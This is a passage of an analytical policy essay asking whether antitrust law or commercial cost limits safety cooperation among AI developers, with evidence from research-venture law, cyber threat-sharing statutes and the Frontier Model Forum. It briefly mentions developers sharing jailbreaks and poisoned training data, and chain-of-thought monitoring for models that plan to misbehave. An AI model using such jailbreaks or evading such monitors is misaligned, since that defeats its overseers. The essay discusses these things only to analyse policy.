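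### What the research acts changed

In the early 1980s, members of Congress worried that American companies were falling behind foreign ones. A 1983 House report, quoted in *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001), estimated that the US share of the world's new technology had dropped from about 75% to 50% in a decade. A second House report argued that joint research would reduce duplicated work and make better use of scarce technical staff.

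The National Cooperative Research Act, which became law in October 1984, was Congress's first statement on how antitrust law treats joint research, according to Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*. Even without the act, courts would probably have applied the rule of reason to most research ventures, so the larger change was the limit to single damages. The Department of Justice explains that the rule of reason applies automatically, but the limit on damages applies only after a public notice of the venture is published. The act also lets a court make a plaintiff pay the defendants' legal fees if the suit was frivolous or in bad faith.

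In 1993, Congress extended the act to joint production, so that companies that had developed a product together could also make it together. It also required the Attorney General to report every year for six years on the act's effect on American competitiveness.

Both acts reduced the antitrust cost a company expects (L), but not the business it would lose by cooperating (C) or the risk that a partner would cheat (D).

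### What companies registered

Link and colleagues counted the ventures listed in public notices. There were 7 in January 1985 and 22 in February, and the monthly number then averaged about 5 for several years. The annual total rose almost every year until 1995, then fell sharply.

The notices from early 1985 are the most informative about companies' fear of antitrust law. Link and colleagues treat them as a backlog of ventures that companies had already formed and registered as soon as they could. One well-known research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, dated from 1982. The threat of treble damages had not stopped these companies from cooperating, but they evidently thought it worth reducing, since registration meant publicly disclosing their partners and research plans.

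The backlog cannot include projects that companies had abandoned or never proposed. Later notices could include some of those projects, but a notice doesn't show whether the venture would have existed without the act. Companies could also keep a venture secret from competitors by not registering it. The count could therefore be higher or lower than the number of ventures the act made possible. It also gives a small project the same weight as a large consortium, because the notices don't list how much each venture spent.

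Even the timing of the notices can mislead readers about when companies cooperated. The office that handled the notices was closed for a reorganization from July to November 1995. Link and colleagues' estimates imply that the closure cut the monthly number of notices by about 82%, though companies presumably kept doing research together during those five months.

A larger problem is that the series starts after the act took effect. Without a comparable count for the years before 1985, nobody can use the series to estimate how many ventures the act caused.

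### Subsidies and foreign competition

To explain why registrations fell after 1995, Link and colleagues compared the number of ventures registered each month from March 1985 to December 1998 with several possible causes, including the US trade balance in advanced technology, industrial production and the number of mergers. Companies registered more ventures when American high-tech trade was doing badly. That result held in every version of the analysis, while the apparent effects of mergers and industrial production did not.

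The researchers then tested whether these relationships had changed at some point, using a method that finds the date of a change from the data. It picked December 1991. They considered three events that might have been responsible:

- The Advanced Technology Program, a Commerce Department scheme that subsidized early-stage research, made its first awards in March 1991.
- Bill Clinton won the presidency in November 1992, which might have led companies to expect stricter antitrust enforcement and seek protection from it.
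- Congress extended the research act in 1993.

Of the three events the researchers considered, only the subsidy program came before the change. This is evidence against the idea that the 1993 extension set off a wave of joint research, though an extension to joint production might not have affected research much anyway. The timing suggests that the subsidies caused the change but doesn't prove it, since another event in 1991 could have had the same effect.

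They attribute the later decline to two developments. American companies' share of world high-tech markets rose from 29.2% in 1994 to 37.5% in 1998, so they had less need to cooperate. Funding for the subsidy program also fell, from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998. The legal protection stayed the same throughout, while companies lost interest in joint research, or at least in registering it, for reasons unrelated to antitrust law.

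The subsidies also affected the count directly. As it stood in 1998, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 295.24 Registration* required a joint venture that won money from the program to notify the antitrust agencies before it received any. A notice from such a venture may show only that its members wanted the subsidy. If the same condition applied from the start of the program, part of the rise and fall in registrations followed the program's budget. The rule would have raised the count even if the number of ventures had stayed the same, though Link and colleagues may be right that the subsidies also led companies to form more of them.

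The effect of legal protection is also hard to isolate in the most famous venture of the period, Sematech, which 14 American chipmakers set up in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods and compete better with Japanese companies. The federal government paid roughly half of its costs, about $100 million a year, until the mid-1990s. The members had antitrust protection, a large subsidy and a common foreign threat at the same time. The government was also encouraging joint research through tax changes, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D* lists alongside the research acts.

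A subsidy can have the same effect as antitrust protection. In the earlier example where antitrust law determined whether a developer joined an agreement, joining was worth −1 to the developer, and L was 2. Removing L would raise the value to +1, and so would a government payment of 2. If both changes came in the same year and the developer joined, an observer could not tell which had led it to join, because either would have been enough.

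The research acts gave companies an easy way to reduce their legal risk, and many used it. Some may not have worked together without it, but we can't tell how many from the counts. The years after 1995 do show that legal protection isn't enough to keep cooperation growing once companies see less to gain from working together.

### The shield for data on cyberattacks

The cybersecurity case has better evidence that fear of antitrust law discouraged cooperation. In their 2014 statement, quoted by Just Security, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some companies hesitated to share threat data, especially with competitors, because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies presumably learned of the problem from companies, but the agencies themselves had no commercial interest in exaggerating it.

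Not all companies feared antitrust liability. American financial companies had shared threat data through a joint center since 1999 without a special statute to protect them. The agencies' 2014 statement mainly helped companies with more cautious lawyers.

Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Besides its antitrust exemption, the act protects companies from other lawsuits over sharing threat information and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). In return, companies must remove personal information that isn't related to the threat.

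Antitrust liability was therefore only one of several risks that Congress reduced in the same statute. A company might have worried more about customers suing over privacy, or about a journalist obtaining its report of a break-in. So even a large rise in sharing after 2015 would not have shown that antitrust law had been the main obstacle.

Just Security's view that the act mattered mainly for its clarity is plausible, but the article gives no figures on how much companies shared before and after the act.

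### How many companies used the federal system

The best figures cover Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched in 2016 to carry out the act. Participants can send and receive machine-readable signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. Joining is voluntary and free. The figures below are from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog.

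| Year | Non-federal participants | Federal participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 219 | 33 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 223 | 45 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 21 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 million |

The non-federal participants included state and local governments and foreign partners, so the number of American companies was even smaller. Participation grew for four years and then fell by about two-thirds, although the antitrust protection was in force the whole time.

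Most participants only received data. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2020) reports that 2 of the 188 participants sent any indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. Some of these may have been government bodies. Hardly any companies were contributing to the system Congress ordered, two to three years after it removed the antitrust risk.

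The number of indicators is a poor guide to how many companies were willing to share, because a few large contributors dominated it. One federal agency had been supplying about 9 million indicators, and the total fell sharply when the agency stopped in 2022. The Record reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

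These figures are a better test of the federal system than of antitrust law. A company that sends data to a government department isn't making an agreement with a competitor, although the system may pass the data on to one. The lawyers' warnings before 2015 were mostly about companies exchanging information directly, through industry centers, membership groups and private conversations. The act protects those exchanges as well, but no one officially counts them, so companies might have ignored the federal system and still shared more with one another.

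### Why companies did not share

The inspector general interviewed participants about their experience in 2017 and 2018. Of 17 that commented on the quality of the data, 11 complained that the indicators came without the background they needed to act on them. A warning that an internet address is dangerous is much less useful without information about who is using the address or what they are trying to steal. Some indicators were false alarms. Other participants had trouble with incompatible file formats or wanted training in sending information back.

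The government had also put little effort into the system. It had no dedicated staff in those years, and its manager spent half of her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. The 2025 review again found too little outreach to new participants. Officials added that companies and agencies struggled to identify the threats relevant to their own industry.

These problems kept B low. A company that contributes has to pay staff to prepare the data, while most of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Removing the antitrust risk doesn't change that. Most participants took the free data and sent nothing, which was cheaper.

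The shield was already in force when the interviews took place, so antitrust law may be missing from these complaints because the act had solved the problem. The complaints also depend on who was asked. The inspector general spoke to participants, whose lawyers had allowed them to join, and in the 2025 review only 10 of the 135 it approached gave any feedback. Many of that review's questions about obstacles concerned federal agencies, which have no reason to fear an antitrust suit.

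Lawyers who advise companies on cybersecurity are more positive about the act. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits it with helping companies share more over the past decade, and cites the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. But the FBI official the firm quotes was praising telephone companies for letting FBI technicians in to help. A company can do that without speaking to a competitor, so the example supports the act's other protections more than its antitrust shield.

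### What happened when the shield lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire on September 30, 2025, which offered a chance to see whether companies would share less data without its protections. A lapse would raise the legal risk of sharing but leave the data about as useful. If antitrust law was the main obstacle to sharing, companies should share less after a lapse.

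Some people predicted that companies would share far less threat information if CISA 2015 expired. CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month* quotes Emily Park, a Democratic Senate staffer, who thought sharing might drop by 80% to 90%. Amy Shuart of the Business Roundtable, a lobby for large companies, expected company lawyers to take over the decision to share from security chiefs. She predicted that the lawyers would notice the missing antitrust protection and that most private sharing would stop.

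Congress let the act expire and then revived it several times:

- It lapsed on September 30, 2025. On November 12, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* records.
- It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a renewal on February 3. The renewal ran to September 30, 2026, and reached back to cover the first gap.
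- A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Information sharing does not seem to have collapsed as predicted. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange data about attacks. In October 2026 he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal of the act, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His statement is more credible because he had warned before the lapse that uncertainty would reduce sharing, and he still wants Congress to renew the act.

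This is still weak evidence about what a permanent loss of protection would do. Daniel was describing a year of temporary extensions, in which the act was in force most of the time. The first gap lasted only six weeks, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal. During the gap, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would have protected sharing retroactively, as Congress eventually did. The agencies' 2014 statement also remained available. A lawyer weighing all this might have let existing exchanges continue for a few weeks, but stopped them if Congress had repealed the act for good.

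Daniel's alliance is also an unusual group to judge by, because its members joined to share and would probably be among the last to stop. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

That distinction is plausible, because much of the legal work comes at the beginning. Before a company's first exchange, its lawyers have to study the law, write rules and approve an agreement. Once they have done this, a short lapse in protection gives them little reason to redo it. A company that hasn't begun has to do all that work for a protection that may disappear in a few months. Temporary protection may therefore be enough to keep AI developers' existing exchanges going, but less useful for persuading them to start new ones.

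The act's troubles also show how easily a legal protection can get caught in a dispute that has nothing to do with antitrust law. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November 2026 to renew the act for ten years. The House had included this in its defense bill, but the Senate had not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, won't support a long renewal without new limits on the government's dealings with social media companies.

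Even a ten-year renewal would not settle how far the act covers AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need, but he would like Congress to add distillation to them.

### The Year 2000 law

Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act in October 1998, when companies were repairing computers that stored only the last two digits of the year. The act temporarily exempted competitors from antitrust law when they worked together to prevent or correct the resulting failures. It also limited the use of companies' statements about the problem as evidence against them.

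Companies did exchange a lot of information, but antitrust relief is only one possible reason. They all faced the same fixed deadline, and a bank whose own computers worked could still suffer if another bank's failed. Securities regulators were also pressing public companies to disclose their preparations. Most companies had much to gain from cooperating and little business to lose, so they would have had reason to do it even if the legal risk had stayed somewhat higher.

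Even though the deadline could not be moved, Congress did not extend the exemption to agreements to fix prices or output, divide markets or boycott anyone.

### Agreements to delay products

The research acts and the 2015 act were no broader. The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* defines a protected venture by its purpose, such as experiments, systematic study or the testing of engineering techniques, so a promise to stop training would probably fall outside it. The 2015 act covers cyber threats and defenses against them. It expressly doesn't permit competitors to exchange information about their future competitive plans, so it wouldn't protect developers that shared release dates.

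The evidence from these laws also comes from cooperation that lost companies little business. Joint research can give its members something new to sell, so C may be negative. Sending a competitor the address of a malicious website loses no customers, so C is close to zero. Companies contributed little to the federal system even when doing so was lawful and lost them almost no business, so there is no reason to assume that they would agree to delay a profitable product as soon as that became lawful.

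A supporter of an exemption could reply that the comparison understates what one might achieve. Joint research in 1984 and sharing threat data in 2015 already carried fairly low legal risk, so Congress had little risk to remove. An agreed delay carries much more, so removing it could have a larger effect. The benefit of cooperating could also be larger, because a developer that fears its next model will help someone make a biological weapon has a stronger reason to act than a company that has found another malicious address. Both points are reasonable, and the historical cases can't refute them. But the same differences mean that the cases aren't evidence that an exemption for delays would work.

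Foreign competition makes the research acts an especially poor guide to whether AI developers would agree to a joint delay. In Link and colleagues' data, American companies registered more joint ventures when they were doing badly against foreign ones, probably because joint research could help them catch up. A delay would instead set them back. The stronger Chinese AI developers become, the more business American developers would expect to lose by holding their models back, so a delay would be harder to agree on.

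An agreed delay is also much more vulnerable than data sharing to partners who don't do their share. In 2018, 243 of the 252 participants in the federal system sent no indicators, but the system kept running because a participant that only takes data does little harm to those that supply it. A developer that broke an agreed delay could take the others' customers within days.

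## What AI developers have and have not done together

AI developers have worked together on safety since 2023 without an antitrust exemption written for them. Their record helps show whether they stop cooperating when it becomes legally risky or when it becomes expensive.

### Warnings shared through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. One of the Forum's original tasks was to give companies a secure way to tell each other about AI risks. Its members signed an agreement to do this in March 2025, 20 months after the launch. It covers three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

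- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as who is trying to break into a model and how
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, at making biological weapons or at acting without human control.

Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The Forum had already tried a simpler version, alerting researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

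The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. That it took this long gives the developers' complaint some support, since warnings about jailbreaks are among the legally safest things competitors can exchange. But antitrust was only part of the lawyers' work. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions protecting intellectual property alongside antitrust compliance, and companies also had to keep dangerous details from leaking.

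By then, members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful research in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether every member contributed or whether most only received information, as happened in the federal system for sharing data on cyberattacks.

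The work has cost the members little. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) puts the Forum's funding for security research and evaluations at more than $10 million over nearly three years. By comparison, the large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and other AI infrastructure, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

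### Data on distillation

A developer that copies models through distillation can spread its accounts across several companies. Suppose a Chinese developer opens 1,000 fake accounts at each of three American companies. Each company sees only its own 1,000 and may mistake them for ordinary customers, but the companies could find the pattern by comparing network addresses. Just Security lists other data that would help, including hashed prompts, which are scrambled so that companies can look for matches without reading them.

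According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced on April 6, 2026, that they were sharing detection methods and information about violations of their terms of service through the Forum. Two months later, Meserole testified that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement. His testimony is the better source, so the exchange was probably narrower than the announcement suggested.

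The Frontier Model Forum's description of its work also suggests caution. Its *FMF Information Sharing* does not list distillation among the things members share, although some distillation campaigns would count as threats. In his written testimony, Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

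No public report describes AI developers deciding together which accounts to close or how to restrict access to new models.

### Joint tests, papers and early access

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results on August 27. They looked for safety problems that each company's own tests might have missed, including a tendency to make up facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

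Neither company's models were clearly better. Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they gave few false answers but also few useful ones.

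Each company learned things from the tests that it could not easily have learned alone. A company is also more believable when it reports that a competitor's model is safer than its own. But this is still the only well-known exchange of its kind between leading developers.

Researchers from competing companies also write papers together. In July 2025, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a monitor look for signs that a model plans to misbehave. The paper warned that some training methods could make this reasoning less informative. It made a nonbinding recommendation that developers measure how well monitors can read the reasoning and consider the result when deciding how to train and release models.

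A joint letter commits its signatories to even less. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and called for "collective action", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Anthropic's Project Glasswing went further than any of these, because it let competitors such as Google and Microsoft study a valuable model early. But Anthropic kept control of the model and could present itself as a leader in security.

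### Promises made to governments

In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks with one another and with governments. The seven included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of these except Meta founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later, so the government's request may have been as important to the Forum's creation as the companies' own wishes.

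Sixteen companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

This promise is the closest developers have publicly come to a shared limit on training, but each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether it has reached that limit. The promise is therefore fairly safe legally, because no company has to stop when a competitor's model fails a test. It is also easy to keep, since a company can choose a limit it does not expect to reach soon.

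The White House accord of September 2026, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, requires even less restraint. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) promised to adopt internal controls, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

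Under deadlines since added to the accord, developers are due to set up safety teams and arrange outside evaluations by December 31, 2026, and to have the internal controls and review committees in place by January 31, 2027. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed these deadlines. LaCasse also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for responsible AI in Britain in December, after a meeting convened by King Charles. The principles call for safe and honest models under human control, but it is also unclear whether they are binding.

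### The planned standards body

The talks that Lehane disclosed on September 15, 2026, were at least partly about an industry standards body. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing one before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on the day of Lehane's briefing.

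Within two weeks the press had a name for it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned their own body, modeled on the organization that polices American stockbrokers. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As far as is publicly known, they had not done so by December 5.

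李's Chinese-language summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more details of the plan. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, which a center in the Commerce Department already does in part.

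None of these functions limits how fast a developer may train its models. The second step Amodei proposed included both common standards and limits on pace. The talks that followed the summer's alarm over AI therefore produced a plan for common standards, which are legally safer, and nothing public on limits on pace. But SAFA would also decide which models need an evaluation. If its members then agreed not to release a model until it had passed, SAFA could delay products, and the legal risk would rise.

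Because of its origins, SAFA is hard to treat as the companies' free choice. 李 relays that the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator but dropped the effort after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, since companies and officials sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

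### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement, which *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls rare. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets, and the companies coordinated with the government to calm the markets.

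In the text, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published, the companies describe three measures:

- They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They are adding safeguards so that their models, including the ones they sell, do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

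The safeguards are the most interesting measure for antitrust because two competitors are removing an ability from their products at about the same time. The companies don't say whether they agreed to do this or decided separately. If they agreed, a plaintiff could call it an agreement to sell a less capable product, but would have trouble showing harm, since almost all customers are better off if nobody can break the encryption on their bank accounts.

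Anthropic and OpenAI published the statement 11 weeks after the subscribers sued them for conspiring, so the lawsuit evidently did not stop them from acting together in public. But they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, which would not be true of a private agreement to slow down. They also lose few customers by taking these measures.

The two companies did not agree to slow their research on cryptography. They defended the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. This may well be right, since other laboratories are working on the same problems, but it also leaves both companies free to keep improving their models.

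### What developers have not done

Developers have not publicly agreed to delay a release, pause development or limit training, and they are not known to have taken joint measures against distillation. Law360 reported in October that AI companies were still asking for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which suggests they had not already arranged a slowdown.

Some AI developers have held models back without agreeing with competitors to do so. For example, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners" because the government asked it to, according to Just Security.

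The table sorts the record by legal risk and by the business a developer would lose.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Business lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers and public letters | Very low | Almost none | Done repeatedly |
| Warnings among Forum members | Low | Almost none | Done under a 2025 agreement |
| The same warnings to other developers | Low | Almost none | Pilot planned in February 2026 |
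| Tests of each other's public models | Low | Little | Done by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 |
| Joint safety promises to governments | Low | Little | Done in 2023, 2024 and 2026 |
| Industry standards body | Low to moderate | Little at first | Planned in September 2026 |
| Restrictions on cryptographic findings and abilities | Low to moderate | Little | Announced in December 2026 |
| Early access for competitors to find security flaws | Moderate | Some | Done through Project Glasswing in 2026 |
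| Data for identifying distillation | Moderate | None; it protects sales | Reported in April 2026, probably limited |
| Joint measures against distillation | High | None; they protect sales | Not known to have happened |
| Joint campaign for a legal limit on training | Very low | High if it succeeds | Not known to have happened |
| Agreed release delay | High | High | Not known to have happened |
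| Coordinated pause or shared limits on training | Very high | Very high | Not known to have happened |

### Whether the boundary follows the law or the cost

Only a few rows of the table help show whether antitrust law stops developers from cooperating or serves as an excuse. The rest fit both explanations. For example, developers have produced papers and warnings, which are legally safe and cheap, but have not agreed to a pause, which is legally risky and expensive.

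The companies have not taken some joint measures against distillation, even though these would protect their sales. That favors the legal explanation, because they had a commercial reason to act. Distrust might also explain why they didn't, since each company would have to let competitors influence whom it serves, but they stopped roughly where a careful lawyer would have advised.

AI developers could lobby together for a legal limit on training without breaking antitrust law. They have not done so, which favors the commercial explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported regulation, but LaCasse describes their latest proposals as separate statements. They may sincerely disagree about what a law should contain, or see little point in a joint bill while the president opposes new rules, but neither reason involves antitrust liability.

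Fear of leaks may explain the Forum's failure to warn outsiders better than either of these explanations. The description of a jailbreak is also a set of instructions for using it, so every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The other two explanations are weaker because sending a startup the description takes little effort, loses almost no business, and would make a boycott claim against the Forum less likely. The Forum's February plan to begin sharing with other leading AI companies shows that it knew outsiders were not being warned.

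The law is also an unlikely reason that developers rarely test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models without any known legal trouble, and other developers could have done the same. The tests take researchers' time and can produce embarrassing results, such as Anthropic's finding about o3. These drawbacks are modest, but a company that expects little benefit from the tests will not run them.

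Developers have accepted some legal risk when cooperating cost them little or made them money. Project Glasswing, the sharing of distillation data and the talks about SAFA all went ahead without an exemption, though each carried more legal risk than a joint paper. Developers are not known to have done anything together that would lose them a lot of business, whether or not the law allowed it. What they have done together therefore tracks commercial cost somewhat more closely than legal risk, with measures against distillation as the main exception. This conclusion rests on very few cases, and my ratings of risk and cost are rough.

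The record is also least reliable for the cooperation that carries the most legal risk. Developers announce joint tests because the tests make them look responsible, but they would have a strong reason to hide an agreement that a court might condemn per se. Even the lawful talks about a standards body stayed private for weeks. If developers had secretly agreed to delay a model, that row of the table would still be empty, and they would appear to be obeying the law. A long secret pause in training is less plausible, because thousands of employees would notice it.

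Government involvement also makes the comparison harder. Officials took part in the promises of 2023, 2024 and 2026, pushed the companies toward SAFA and advised them on the cryptography findings. Federal enforcers are unlikely to sue over something the White House has just requested, so L falls somewhat. But a company that refuses also risks angering the president, so when a company signs, nobody can tell whether the lower legal risk or the political pressure persuaded it.

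In 2026 political pressure also discouraged developers from slowing down or joining a pause, but not from promising audits. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on September 14 Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" and belittled Anthropic and OpenAI's push to slow down. Two weeks later he welcomed the companies' accord and told reporters that they would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

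### Who was missing

SpaceXAI has signed joint promises but stayed out of most of the practical work. It joined the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord as xAI. It does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum and did not take part in the three-company talks about a standards body. Antitrust law does not explain its absence from the Forum well, because six large companies joined under the same law.

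Smaller developers are also missing from the Forum, though some have made public promises. Cohere, whose chief executive calls Amodei's plan a cartel, signed the White House commitments in a second round in September 2023 and also signed the Seoul commitments. A smaller developer cannot receive the Forum's warnings unless the members admit it.

SAFA's planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, although those companies could face evaluation later if their models became capable enough. Those left out would avoid the early burden but might have little say in the standards later applied to them. The gap also creates a problem for the three founders, because any restraint they accepted would leave Meta and SpaceXAI free to sell to the founders' customers.

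## Commercial and strategic reasons not to cooperate

AI developers have avoided joint measures that would lose them a lot of business, and Anthropic's finances show how much they could lose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and describes this growth as slow by the company's standards. Another quarter of growth at that rate would add about $7.6 billion. If Anthropic held back a model and its growth halved as a result, it would lose $3.8 billion of sales in three months, compared with an expected antitrust cost of $90 million in the earlier example of an agreement between chief executives.

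If Anthropic lost sales, it could cut some costs, but not by as much as its revenue fell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion and notes that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it has to earn or raise most of the $750 billion.

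The $3.8 billion figure is based on competitors continuing while Anthropic waits. If competitors waited too, customers would have no better model to switch to, and Anthropic might lose far less. It would still owe the minimum payments, though it could use some of the spare computing power to serve customers.

Anthropic also told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best models. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei has proposed legal speed limits on using AI this way. Wanting a limit for everyone is consistent with planning to win without one, but the filing shows how much business Anthropic would give up if it alone observed the limit.

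Companies write these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so they tend to list every conceivable risk. They also want to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the filing makes the company look more commercial than it is.

### What Anthropic owes its investors

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public, but its legal duties to shareholders do not force it to race. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against other interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names two of these: the people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside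 shareholders therefore can't replace the board for choosing safety over profit.

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in the article, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for computing depends on lenders and investors, and a long pause might frighten them. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive for wanting a high share price but also gives them a charitable one.

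### Trade secrets

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their methods from one another even when sharing them would be lawful. When it announced a new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) promised regular public reports on the risks of its models but reserved the right to remove some passages for reasons of legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Antitrust could fall under legal compliance, but Anthropic did not mention it.

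Outside reviewers will see the reports with few or no redactions, so Anthropic is willing to show its secrets to an independent expert. Its worry about intellectual property mainly explains why it would not show them to OpenAI.

### The race, China and Washington

Some employees believe that their companies simply want to win. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning about the danger but thought the company was trying its best. Neither statement shows what the executives would do if they could lawfully agree on a slower pace.

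*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's argument that powerful AI will arrive anyway, so developers who care about safety need to be among the leaders.

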